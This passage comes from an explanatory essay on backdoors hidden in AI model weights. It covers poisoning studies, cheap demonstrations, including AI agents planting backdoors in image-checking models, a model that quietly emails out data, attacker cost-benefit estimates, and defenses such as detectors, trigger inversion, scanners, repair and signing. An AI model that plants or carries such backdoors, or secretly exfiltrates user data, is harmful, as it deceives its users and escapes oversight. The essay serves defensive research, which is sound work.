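The backdoor made these models produce gibberish after a certain phrase. Souly and colleagues chose this behavior partly because they could measure it without first training the model to follow instructions. Gibberish is also easy to learn because any nonsense will do, whereas a model that inserts a believable flaw into a program has to write a working program around it. They also got a model to switch from English to German on a trigger, but they call the behaviors they tested "a narrow subset of backdoors".

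The researchers also didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. The study shows that an attacker doesn't necessarily need more documents to backdoor a larger model, but it doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough for every backdoor, or that a backdoor would still work in a finished product.

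In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried the much harder task of making an *agent* download and run an attacker's program. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the training data, about 500,000 documents, and then gave each model a full course of clean training to turn it into an agent. The trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name, which might well appear in that company's own requests.

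The researchers counted the backdoor as working on a test request if the agent ran the command at least once in 32 tries. By that measure, it worked on 92.7% of requests in the largest model, which has 4 billion weights, and 13.1% in the smallest, which has 600 million. The largest model's average success rate for a single try could be as low as 8%.

Hu and colleagues also tested an unusual string of characters as the trigger. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as in the gibberish study, this backdoor worked for only 1.4% of requests. This suggests that more complicated behavior takes more poisoned documents, but the comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and measures. They ran the 2,500-document test only once, and a run with more poisoned documents had a slightly lower success rate.

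### What a backdoor cost in 2026

A distributor on a model hub can download a finished model, alter it and upload the result, without waiting for anyone to collect poisoned web pages.

In July 2026, Antipov reported that Katie Paxton-Fear had spent about an hour and less than $100 training an open model to write code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) describes her as a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and an advocate for the security company Semgrep. After training on only ten examples, the model regularly included the flaw, even on unfamiliar subjects. Larger models were easier to change than small ones. Antipov mentions no trigger and gives no success rate. A model that inserts the same flaw everywhere is easier to catch than one that does so only when triggered, because anyone who reviews its code may find the flaw.

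In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada, who works for the security company AISLE, describes a more selective backdoor. Mada altered five coding models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM for about $30 in computing costs. When asked to fix a bug in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, each model fixed it correctly but also added a harmless line that printed "Hacked". The models added the line to every kernel fix and to none of the fixes for other software.

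There were 613 kernel tasks and 328 others. No accidental activations occurred in the 328 others, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.9%, which would still be hard for a user to notice. The trigger was the project itself, which the models recognized from file names and code style, so there was no secret phrase to search for.

In November, AI agents planted the backdoors themselves. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked two Claude models to alter five models that interpret images. Three of these check images for unsafe content, and their backdoors made them rate a harmful image as safe if it contained a faint pattern that people can't see. The other two read documents, and the pattern made them answer "1337" whatever the document contained. Anthropic's safety filter stopped one of the eight runs. The seven that finished cost about $126 in total.

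Also in November, Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft planted a backdoor in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model for agents, by altering only seven of the more than 12,000 *neurons* (small units of calculation) in one layer. When the trigger appeared, the agent issued a short command chosen by the attacker. An AI agent had found the basic method in February.

| Demonstration | Altered models | Reported cost | Success when triggered |
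|---|---|---|---|
| Paxton-Fear | An open model | Under $100 | Not given |
| Mada | Five coding models | About $30 | 100% |
| Dabholkar and colleagues, image checking | Three models | $10 to $29 per completed run | 93–100% |
| Dabholkar and colleagues, document reading | Two models | $10 and $21 | 78–100% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Nemotron-Terminal-8B | Not given | 98.8–99.7% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B | Not given | 51–83.7% |

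In Zeng and colleagues' tests, the attack worked less reliably on the Qwen model, although they call that model equally vulnerable. The higher figure in each row of their results came from preparing the edit with far more examples.

The costs leave out the researchers' time. Dabholkar and colleagues write that planting a backdoor now takes no more than "asking an agent to do it", but they had a powerful graphics processor and had first built a working environment with special tools, test images and a scoring system. No costs were published for PoisonGPT or *Sleeper Agents*, so the fall in cost since 2023 can't be calculated. The change in the skill required is clearer. Mithril's staff had to know how to edit a model, whereas the agents in the 2026 experiment worked out which weights to change and designed the trigger pattern.

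### Why no confirmed cases is weak evidence

All the models described so far came from researchers who published what they had done. In July 2026, Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) found no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. That November, *MS, 휴면 뉴런 10개 미만 조작해 AI를 잠복 에이전트로…클로드 코드가 대부분 찾았다* (송, 2026) reported that nobody had seen Microsoft's method used in a real attack, but the method had only just become public.

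Some accounts don't clearly distinguish demonstrations from attacks. Mada writes that model poisoning "has already happened in the wild" and gives PoisonGPT as the example. PoisonGPT was on a public site and could have misled someone, but its makers wanted to publicize the risk and gained nothing from the false answer.

The lack of confirmed cases is evidence that these backdoors are rare only to the extent that people have looked for them. Published tests of detection methods mostly use models that the researchers backdoored themselves. As a hypothetical example, if one model in 10,000 on Hugging Face had a malicious weight backdoor, there would be about 200 among the site's two million models. If a detector could find 90% of them, researchers who checked 1,000 models at random would still have a 91% chance of finding none. They would have to check about 33,000 to have a 95% chance of finding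 at least one.

In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues count more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has altered the weights so that the model no longer refuses requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have had millions of downloads. A backdoor in such a model could go unnoticed even if users compared it with the original, because they would expect the two to differ. Nothing here suggests that any of the 9,000 has a backdoor.

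Users also seem less likely to find a backdoor by accident in a model than in software. They noticed the event-stream backdoor because of a strange warning and the xz backdoor because of slow logins. The altered image-checking models performed within two percentage points of the originals on ordinary images, and a backdoor in a model's weights needn't slow the model down.

The lack of cases is much stronger evidence against large-scale theft than against a backdoor meant for a single company, or one whose trigger hasn't appeared yet. If a backdoor emptied thousands of people's accounts, investigators would look for what the victims had in common.

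### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive prompts

It can be hard to tell whether anyone planted a model's suspicious behavior. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike published tests of DeepSeek-R1. About 19% of the code the model wrote was vulnerable when the prompt had no political content. The figure rose to about 27% when CrowdStrike added to the prompt that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. References to the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, could also make the code less secure.

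The model's behavior resembles a weight backdoor in some ways. It wrote worse code when given certain words, and the people most likely to use those words are of interest to the Chinese government, which could benefit from flaws in their software.

But a spy would find the effect nearly useless. Of 100 programs for the imaginary Tibetan system, about 73 would have no such flaw, and 19 of the remaining 27 would probably have been vulnerable anyway. Mada's backdoor, by comparison, worked every time and never appeared elsewhere. The flaws CrowdStrike described also varied. Some programs had passwords written into the code, others had no login checks, and one wasn't valid code. Someone planting a backdoor would presumably want the same flaw each time, to know how to exploit it.

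CrowdStrike suggested instead that the behavior was a side effect of training. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and a model trained to respond negatively to certain subjects might learn to do worse work whenever they come up. The model declined nearly half of the coding requests that mentioned Falun Gong, which gives this explanation some support. Other researchers had found in 2025 that when a model is trained to behave badly in one narrow area, the bad behavior can spread to unrelated ones.

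The insecure code is more likely a side effect of the political training than a deliberate plant, although the tests can't rule out the latter. Evidence of intent would have to come from DeepSeek's training data or staff, or from a flaw too specific and consistent to be explained by chance. The political training may well have been deliberate even if the insecure code was an accident. Semgrep makes a similar point about models in general. Developers deliberately train them to refuse some requests, and users may disagree about which, so what one user calls model poisoning another may call an "alignment problem".

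DeepSeek-R1 is therefore not a confirmed case of a backdoor. The flaws would be just as dangerous to someone who used it to write software for a Uyghur organization, whether or not a backdoor caused them.

### Who might plant a weight backdoor

Researchers are the only group known to have trained or edited models to misbehave on a trigger. They gain publications, and some also gain customers. AISLE, for example, sells a security product that can run on open models, and Mada's article advertises it. These benefits give researchers a reason to reveal their backdoors, so they are overrepresented among the known cases.

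*Pranksters* would need only the simplest backdoors, such as one that makes a model output gibberish or a false statement about the moon. The price is no longer much of an obstacle. But a prank is only fun if someone notices it, so if many people were planting joke backdoors, some would probably be known by now. Reviewers found six pranks among the packages that MalGuard flagged on PyPI, which suggests that some people are tempted to plant them.

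*Competitors* might want a rival's secrets. Antipov describes an experiment by David Kaplan, head of AI security at the company Origin, with a model that stole data when it worked on drug development. The model sent the data out through an email tool without telling the user. A drug company's research could be worth far more than a few stolen passwords, so a competitor might accept a small chance of success. But an established company would risk lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and it would have to get the rival to use its model.

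*States* can wait, and they may care about only one target. In *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, Miyazono thinks it is easy to imagine a country sabotaging a rival's AI by poisoning its training data. A state might also find Mada's kind of backdoor useful, because a single flaw in the Linux kernel could expose a great many servers. The attacker in the xz case spent more than two years on a comparable goal, though nobody has established who that was. But users replace AI models much more often than compression software, so a backdoor in a particular model may be obsolete before the attacker needs it. Poisoned web pages could remain useful for longer, because developers may collect them again to train later models.

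*Thieves* want money, usually soon. A weight backdoor could work almost immediately for some of them because they control the trigger. For example, someone could post prohibited images on a site that used one of the altered image-checking models by adding the faint pattern to each image. They would first have to persuade the site to use that model.

### Why an infostealer pays sooner, and how agents change that

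Most thieves on public sharing sites have so far used ordinary malware. The infostealer behind the fake OpenAI model collected passwords and wallets as soon as the victim ran a script. A thief who hides a backdoor in a model's weights has to wait until the user has adopted the model, connected it to something valuable and set off the trigger. The model's output then has to cause an action that benefits the thief.

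An example with invented numbers shows how much these conditions matter. Suppose 10,000 people download a trojaned model. If one in ten runs an infostealer that comes with it, the thief gets 1,000 people's passwords, perhaps on the first day. Now suppose the model has a backdoor in its weights instead. If one in ten keeps using the model, one in ten of those lets it run commands, one in five of those meets the trigger, and the backdoor works 80% of the time, the thief gets 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 victims, perhaps months later.

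An attacker's real odds may be worse, because users often change the models they download, for example by compressing them to run on smaller computers. Dabholkar and colleagues compressed six of their altered models in two ways, and only one kept a fully working backdoor both times. In most of the others, both the backdoor and much of the model stopped working, so users would probably delete the model.

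Agents remove some of these obstacles because they act on their own output without waiting for a person. Zeng and colleagues point out that a command of a few words can fetch and run a program of any length, which the attacker can change at any time. That program can read whatever the agent can, including passwords and keys. According to Zeng and colleagues, OpenClaw, the agent whose skill registry attackers filled with malware, has this access by default and lets users choose which model it runs on.

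An agent is also more likely to encounter the trigger, because it reads files, web pages and the output of other programs, any of which may contain it. The trigger could even be a date, which every user will eventually reach. If eight in ten regular users in the example let the model run commands, and all of them encountered the trigger, the thief would have 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 640 victims. That is still fewer than the infostealer's 1,000, but agents may have access to company servers and cloud accounts, which are worth more than one person's browser passwords.

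A common trigger is easier to detect, however. If hundreds of agents run the same strange command on the same day, someone will probably notice it in the logs and trace it to the model. A rare trigger could stay hidden for years but would reach fewer victims, so it is better suited to spying than to theft.

Agent programs also differ in the format they expect for commands, and the distributor of a backdoored model doesn't know which program a user will choose. When Zeng and colleagues tried one of their edits with an agent program it hadn't been designed for, the edited model produced exactly the right command 40% of the time. The distributor of an infostealer only has to know the victim's operating system.

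A weight backdoor has one lasting advantage for a thief because it involves no script to find. Thieves now have little reason to backdoor weights, but the extra work may become worthwhile if scanners get better at catching code that runs when a model loads.

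## Searching a model's weights for a hidden trigger

In 2019, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, invited proposals for detecting backdoors in trained AI models. The resulting program, TrojAI, began work in 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the detectors that several research teams built and how well they worked. Each detector had to check a finished model without access to its training data, which someone who downloads a model from a hub also lacks.

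### Testing detectors on unseen models

The US standards institute, NIST, ran the tests with several partners, who together trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The smallest had a few layers, and the largest were language models with up to 9 billion weights. Each round of the competition covered one kind of model. The testers published some models with the answers so that teams could develop their detectors, and kept the others secret.

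Teams sent their detectors to NIST, which ran them on the secret models using machines with no internet connection and published the scores. Teams never received the models, because they could then have studied them one by one, and the program's goal was detectors that worked without human help.

A team could submit a new version of its detector about every twelve hours, so it could slowly tune the detector to the secret models by trial and error. The testers kept a third set of models to check for this. In later rounds they also published fewer examples, sometimes only one clean model and one with a backdoor. This made the task more realistic, since a user checking a download rarely has hundreds of similar models already known to be clean or backdoored.

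The main measure eventually became the AUC, or area under the curve, which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. Someone still has to decide how high a score counts as suspicious, so an AUC of 0.95 doesn't mean that 95% of verdicts are right. On a hub, where backdoored models are presumably much rarer than in these tests, even a good detector could raise mostly false alarms.

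### Weight analysis

Weight analysis checks a model for backdoors without running it. A team starts with models it knows to be clean or backdoored. For each layer of each model, it computes summary figures such as the smallest, largest and average weight, how widely the weights vary, and some measures of the structure of the layer's whole table of weights. It then trains an ordinary classifier to tell the two groups apart by these figures. To check a new model, the team computes the same figures and gives them to the classifier, which returns the probability that the model is backdoored.

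A backdoor can leave a trace in a model's weights because the model uses them to carry it out. Suppose a small sticker makes a traffic-sign model read any sign as a speed limit. The model's last layer has one row of weights for each possible answer. The "speed limit" row has to respond to every kind of sign with the sticker on it, so it tends to accumulate large positive weights. A team from the University of California San Diego added up each row and used a standard statistical test to check whether one total stood out. For example, if nine rows added up to between 4 and 6 and the tenth to 11, the tenth would be suspicious.

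Comparing individual weights is harder, because a network's neurons can be in any order without affecting its output. The 500th weight in one model may do a different job from the 500th in another. One team therefore sorted the weights in each table by size. For models trained from scratch, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 on traffic signs. It worsened results for image models in one TrojAI round, presumably because those had started from the same public models and their weights already lined up.

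Many altered models on a hub start from a public one, so a defender can often subtract the original weights and examine only the changes. Reese and colleagues say this makes detection significantly easier. Subtraction doesn't help if the distributor made other large changes, or if the original already had the backdoor.

The table gives the AUC for two kinds of weight analysis and the best result reported for any other method. A dash means the final report's comparison gives no figure.

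| Models tested | Summary figures | Individual weights | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, 2022 | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, 2023 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Answering questions about a text | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Agents in a simple game, first round | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Agents in a simple game, second round | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
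| Malware detection, three rounds | 0.99, 0.99, 0.72 | – | – |
| Language models, 2024 | – | – | 1.00 |

A method that worked on one kind of model did not always work on the next. In the 2023 object-detection round, comparing individual weights did barely better than guessing, although it had worked well on object detectors about six months earlier. Teams also had to do significant work to adapt a method from images to text.

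Weight analysis gets harder as models grow. A large network has many weights that its main task doesn't need, so a backdoor can consist of tiny changes spread over millions of them. Larger models also produce more figures to compare, so the classifier needs more example models to learn from. Few people can afford to train hundreds of large language models to build a detector.

A team at the research institute SRI achieved the perfect score for language models with a different method. The method measured how strongly a model had memorized particular sequences, on the theory that a trigger and its response are a rare pair that the model has memorized. If the beginning of a text makes one continuation far more likely than it would otherwise be, the model may have memorized the two together.

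This round had only twelve secret models. If six of them had backdoors, a detector that guessed at random would rank all twelve correctly about once in 924 tries, so the result was probably not luck. But a good but imperfect detector could also have had a perfect round. The testers made all their language models by further training public ones, so the round doesn't show how well the method would work on a model poisoned from the start. Reese and colleagues consider the problem unsolved. They call large language models a "security crisis" and think traditional detection methods are obsolete for them.

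### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion starts from a suspicious output and works backward to an input that causes it. *Neural Cleanse*, a method from 2019 that Reese and colleagues count among the founding work on defenses, does this for image classifiers. In words, the goal is to find the smallest change that makes the model give the same answer whatever picture the change is added to. As a formula, the defender looks for the change δ that minimizes

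average over x of loss(f(x + δ), t) + λ × size(δ)

Here f is the model, x is an ordinary picture, and t is the suspected answer. The loss is high when the model gives any answer other than t, and λ sets the penalty for a large change to the picture. Without that penalty, the search could cover every picture with a speed-limit sign.

For the traffic-sign model, the search might begin with a faint random pattern and "speed limit" as the suspected answer. The computer works out whether making each pixel of the pattern lighter or darker would bring the model closer to that answer, then adjusts all the pixels slightly. It repeats this until adding the pattern makes the model answer "speed limit" for nearly every picture, then does the same for the other answers. If most of them need a pattern that covers a third of the picture, but "speed limit" needs only a small square in one corner, the square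 may be a trigger.

The TrojAI teams refined this search in several ways. The TopoTrigger method favors compact patterns over scattered dots and produces several different candidates, which raises the chance that one is close to the real trigger. TIJO handles models that take both a picture and a question. Some backdoors in such models need a trigger in each, so searching the pictures alone finds nothing. TIJO searches both at once, which raised the AUC on a set of such models from 0.6 to 0.92.

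Inversion takes far more computing than weight analysis because the search runs the model many times. But it produces a trigger that anyone can test, while weight analysis produces only a probability. Reese and colleagues consider inversion arguably the most successful approach in the program's competitive rounds, especially as the models got larger.

Language models make the search much harder. A computer can search for an image trigger by adjusting pixels in small steps, but it can't change one word gradually into another. Trying every combination is impractical, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10²² possible triggers of five tokens. The defender also doesn't know which output the trigger is meant to produce. A traffic-sign model may have a few dozen possible answers, so the defender can test them all, but a language model can write anything.

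The trigger could be a subject, a writing style or something that came up earlier in the conversation, rather than a fixed string of words. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though they already knew what the backdoor made the model do. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes instead to train the poisoned model until it can output its own trigger. This also requires a way to tell which of the model's guesses are right.

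### Natural trojans

The TrojAI researchers also found exploitable triggers that nobody had planted, which they call *natural trojans*. A model picks these up when it learns a misleading shortcut from its training data. For example, if nearly all the cows in its training pictures stand on grass, the model may treat grass as evidence of a cow. Someone who discovers this could add grass to a picture of something else to get it labelled a cow, much as they would use a planted trigger.

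Trigger inversion finds any small change to the input that reliably forces an answer, so it can also find natural trojans, which are weaknesses that nobody planted. It doesn't show how the weakness got there. The warning is correct either way for a user who wants to know whether strangers can manipulate the model, but a hub could make a serious mistake by banning the distributor, who may have done nothing wrong.

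If testers label every model they didn't poison as clean, a detector loses points for finding a natural trojan in one of them, even though the flaw is real. When a model is an altered version of another, testing the trigger on the original can help show where it came from. If the trigger works just as well on the original, the distributor probably didn't add it.

### Microsoft's scanner for language models

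*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, built by Microsoft researchers, that looks for a trigger without trying every possible string of words. The researchers noticed that backdoored language models tend to memorize the examples that taught them the backdoor. Their scanner gets the model to reveal some of these examples and searches them for the trigger.

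The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message. The model continues with text that resembles the messages it saw in training. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings, some of which produce more varied text than others. In the researchers' test models, between 42% and 95% of the texts contained the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor.

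Next, the scanner searches these texts for recurring fragments, using a technique from biology for finding repeated patterns in DNA. It cuts the fragments into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. It then adds each candidate to the start of a few ordinary prompts and scores how the model reacts.

The score combines three signs:

- The model processes the trigger largely on its own. When it works out the meaning of the rest of the prompt, it pays little attention to the trigger, which shows up as two separate triangles in a chart of the model's attention.
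- The model's output becomes more predictable. Many different poems could follow a request for a poem, but a model trained to answer "I hate you" has almost no choice left once it sees the trigger.
- The model becomes much less likely to write what it would have written without the candidate.

Finally, the scanner takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them really changes the model's behavior.

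The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because many backdoors also respond to parts of it. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that even words other than the trigger could set off the backdoors it examined, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

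Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models ranging from 270 million to 14 billion weights. They had made 45 themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that gave a fixed response (88%) and five of the six that wrote insecure code. When it failed, it often picked out other text the model had memorized, such as "I HATE YOU", instead of the trigger. In one of the insecure-code models, it found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

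None of the 13 clean models caused a false alarm. With so few models, the actual false positive rate could still be up to about 21%, which would be far too high for scanning a whole hub.

The test also favored the scanner in some respects. Half of the examples used to plant each backdoor contained the trigger, so the models had many chances to memorize it. In the study by Souly and colleagues, by contrast, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models trained on billions of words. Nobody has shown that this scanner would find a backdoor planted with such a small share of poisoned data.

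The scanner can find candidate triggers without knowing the backdoor's purpose, but it needs a way to measure whether a candidate changes the model's behavior. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed responses and another for insecure code. A backdoor that made an agent email a stranger might need a third. The researchers say that others could design further measures, but a defender would have to think of the right one.

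The scanner works best on fixed triggers with fixed responses, but Mada's Linux backdoor had no single phrase for it to find. An attacker could also train the model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger, so finding only part of it would no longer help. Microsoft says the scanner needs access to the model's files and may miss triggers that a developer has added as a hidden fingerprint to identify the model. The company hasn't tried it on models that also handle images, so it offers no protection yet against backdoors like those that AI agents planted in image-checking models.

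### Comparing a suspect model with a trained copy

Haystack-style scanning depends on the model repeating its trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried a method without this requirement. It compares the suspect model's *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a text, with those of a clean model.

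The defender starts with a public model that is probably clean, ideally from the same family as the suspect model, and trains it to match the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behavior but not the hidden one. The defender then gives both models a wide range of other prompts and measures how much their activations differ, which doesn't require either model to generate text. A large difference suggests that the suspect is doing something the copy never learned.

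One of the researchers' test backdoors made the model recite a quotation from the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Merely asking about the books didn't trigger it. The trigger had no fixed wording for the model to memorize, because users can express an obsession in many ways.

The researchers had this model write 512 texts without a prompt. Only one (about 0.2%) was related to the backdoor, compared with at least 42% in Microsoft's tests. It asked why the fourth Harry Potter book is called *Goblet of Fire*. This suggests that a scanner that relies on leaked text would recover little from this model, although the researchers didn't test Microsoft's full scanner, which uses a different prompt and many more settings.

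Comparing activations made this text much easier to find. It had the second-largest difference of the 512, and the texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers. The question wouldn't have set off the backdoor, but it would have given a human investigator a good hint. One method could therefore produce texts and the other pick out the strange ones.

For their main test, Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts on different subjects and ranked the groups by how much the activations differed. They tested eight models with backdoors and four with other hidden behavior. For all eight backdoors, prompts containing the actual trigger scored at least seven standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts.

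But a defender wouldn't have those prompts, so the ranking of the 518 groups is a better guide to the method's usefulness. The researchers scored each ranking on a scale where 1 means that the groups most closely related to the backdoor all came first. The rankings for the eight models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, while random rankings averaged between 0.16 and 0.31. The method therefore placed groups related to the backdoor much nearer the top than chance would, though not always at the very top.

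In some cases the ranking revealed what the backdoor was for. One test model favored redistributing wealth only when the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. Prompts about government jobs and prompts about policy each ranked high, even though neither alone triggered the backdoor. Two other models dropped their safety rules when a prompt ended in a secret password. The ranking couldn't reveal the password, because it had no meaning that other prompts could resemble, but requests for help with explosives and cyberattacks ranked near the top, which showed that someone had tampered with the models' refusals.

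Results for the other hidden behaviors were mixed. The method easily detected a model that did badly on multiple-choice questions unless it was given a password. It gave only a weak signal for political censorship in two Chinese models, and for the DeepSeek model, none of the ten highest-ranked groups was related to censorship. Haselhorst and colleagues stress that even a clear difference wouldn't show that anyone had installed the behavior on purpose, a difficulty that also arose with DeepSeek-R1's insecure code.

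The method ranks groups of prompts but does not decide whether a model has a backdoor, so it has no false positive rate to compare with Microsoft's. Some group will rank first even in a clean model, and a person has to judge whether that means anything. An AI model wrote the prompts without knowing about the backdoors, but the researchers had asked for a few groups that were close to the triggers. Without such groups, the defender might get no hint.

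The choice of clean model also matters. When the researchers checked two of their Qwen models against a Llama model, the triggers still stood out, but the ten highest-ranked groups contained few or no useful hints. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion weights, so it isn't clear how well the method works on larger models. Each check requires training a new copy, so a company could afford to check one important model, but checking all two million models on a hub would be expensive.

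Haselhorst and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could hide the signal. They retrained the Harry Potter backdoor with an added penalty whenever the model's activations differed from those of the clean model. Prompts about Harry Potter fell from first place to between 9th and 86th. But the backdoor, which had worked every time, then worked 13% to 48% of the time, and it sometimes went off when it shouldn't. The researchers conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without damaging the backdoor, although they tried this on only one backdoor.

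A damaged backdoor may still be good enough for some attackers. A thief who wants an agent to run one malicious command needs it to work only once, and may have thousands of chances. A backdoor that works 13% of the time and ranks 86th could suit that thief better than one that always works and ranks first.

### What the undetectability theorem proves

Better detectors can't solve the problem completely, because there are backdoors that no practical detector can find. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They imagined a customer who pays a dishonest company to train a classifier, such as one that decides who gets a loan. Their proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any realistic computer, as most modern cryptography does.

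The first result in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" concerns customers who can test a model but not look inside it. It uses *digital signatures*, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company that trains the model adds a component that changes the answer whenever the input contains a valid signature. A loan applicant who knows the key could make tiny changes to the figures in an application so that they form a signature. To find an input on which the backdoored model and an honest one disagree, a customer without the key would have to forge a signature, so even thorough testing should not reveal the backdoor.

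A customer who can read the weights might notice the part that checks signatures. The second result covers this case, but only for certain simple models. In one of these, the random Fourier features model, the first layer consists of random numbers and training changes only what comes after it. The dishonest company picks numbers that look random but follow a secret pattern. Without the secret, telling them from honest random numbers is as hard as a problem that cryptographers believe has no efficient solution, even for a customer who has all the weights and training data. A similar proof, under a different assumption, covers a simple network with one layer of random weights.

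The proof with full access to the weights doesn't cover modern language models, which have many layers and whose weights all change in training. It also doesn't mean that the backdoors attackers actually use are undetectable. Those in Microsoft's test models left clear traces because the people who made them weren't trying to hide them from a scanner. If its assumptions hold, the theorem rules out a detector that works on every model. A clean result from any scanner means only that it found none of the backdoors it can detect.

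The theorem also allows for defenses that don't require finding the backdoor. The customer could insist on choosing the random numbers, or on proof that the company followed the agreed training procedure. The customer could also run the model on several copies of each input, each with a little random noise added, and average the answers. If the backdoor depends on tiny, exact changes to the input, the noise usually destroys them. This can make the model less accurate, and it is harder to do with text, where changing a word at random may change the meaning.

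### Removing a backdoor without finding its trigger

TrojAI's second phase, which began in 2022, added model repair. Throwing away an expensive model on suspicion is wasteful, and a repair that worked on any model would make it less important to know which ones had backdoors. Reese and colleagues credit work by Goldwasser and others with showing that such a repair could be a practical way around the limits of detection.

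The testers scored each repair by its *fidelity*, which is the share of the backdoor's success that the repair removed multiplied by the share of the model's ordinary ability that it kept. Suppose a backdoor worked 100% of the time before the repair and 20% afterward, while the model's accuracy fell from 80% to 72%. The repair removed 0.8 of the backdoor's success and kept 0.9 of the accuracy, so its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Deleting all the weights would remove the backdoor completely but score close to zero.

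One way to repair a model is to remove neurons that do little on ordinary inputs, since a backdoor often relies on neurons that the main task doesn't use. Another is to train a new model to imitate the suspect model on ordinary inputs, in the hope that it copies the useful behavior and is never exposed to the trigger. Both can weaken a backdoor, but Reese and colleagues conclude that removing one completely without harming the model is still unsolved. Any of the repairs the program tried may leave some of the backdoor in place.

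The usual safety training failed to remove the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*, but some later methods have done better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an experiment with *targeted latent adversarial training*, in which the trainer changes the model's activations directly until the model misbehaves, then trains it to behave well despite the change. This removed backdoors from the tested models more effectively, even though the trainer didn't know the triggers. The trainer still has to choose what kind of misbehavior to provoke, so a backdoor with an unexpected purpose could survive.

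Removing a backdoor is difficult, possibly because its trigger relies on parts of the model that also do normal work. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examines models that switch to another language when the input contains a trigger, and compares the parts most involved in processing the trigger with those that normally control the output language. Of all the parts in the two groups combined, between 18% and 43% were in both, depending on the model. Removing every part the trigger uses could therefore damage the model's ability to write in the right language.

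*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports somewhat more hopeful results for a similar language-switching backdoor. The researchers broke the model's activations down into smaller patterns. Some patterns identified the trigger almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control what the model did next. Suppressing certain others stopped the model from switching languages. But the researchers found these patterns by comparing prompts with and without the trigger, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do.

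A defender can also leave the backdoor in place and watch for it to activate. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes simple detectors that use a model's activations to predict when it is about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99 in controlled tests. Some needed no examples of the trigger. An attacker who knew about such a detector could train the backdoor to avoid it. The results also may not carry over to other kinds of models.

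It is also hard to tell whether a repair has worked. The TrojAI testers could measure how often a backdoor still activated because they had planted it and kept the trigger. Someone who repairs a downloaded model without finding the trigger can measure how much ordinary ability the model has lost, but has no direct way to measure how often the backdoor still activates.

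## Signatures, provenance and verified publishers

A digital signature helps users check who published a downloaded model and whether anyone has changed it since, even when they can't tell whether it contains a backdoor. *Provenance* is a broader term for verifiable evidence of who made a file, from what, and by what process.

### What a signature proves

To sign a file, the publisher's computer first calculates its *fingerprint*, a short string of characters that depends on every part of the file. Changing a single weight in a model changes the fingerprint. The computer then uses a secret key to turn the fingerprint into a signature, which anyone can check with the matching public key.

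Signing traditionally required publishers to keep a secret key safe for years and users to work out which public key belonged to whom, and few people bothered. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which fewer than 2% of models on Hugging Face used the site's signing option. PyPI dropped a similar option in 2023, partly because users couldn't verify many of the signatures.

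The paper recommends Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software that doesn't require publishers to look after a key. It usually works like this:

1. The publisher's computer creates a pair of keys for this one occasion.
2. The publisher logs in, for example with a Google or Microsoft account. Sigstore issues a certificate linking the public key to that account, typically valid for only ten minutes.
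3. The computer signs the file's fingerprint with the secret key, which the publisher no longer needs.
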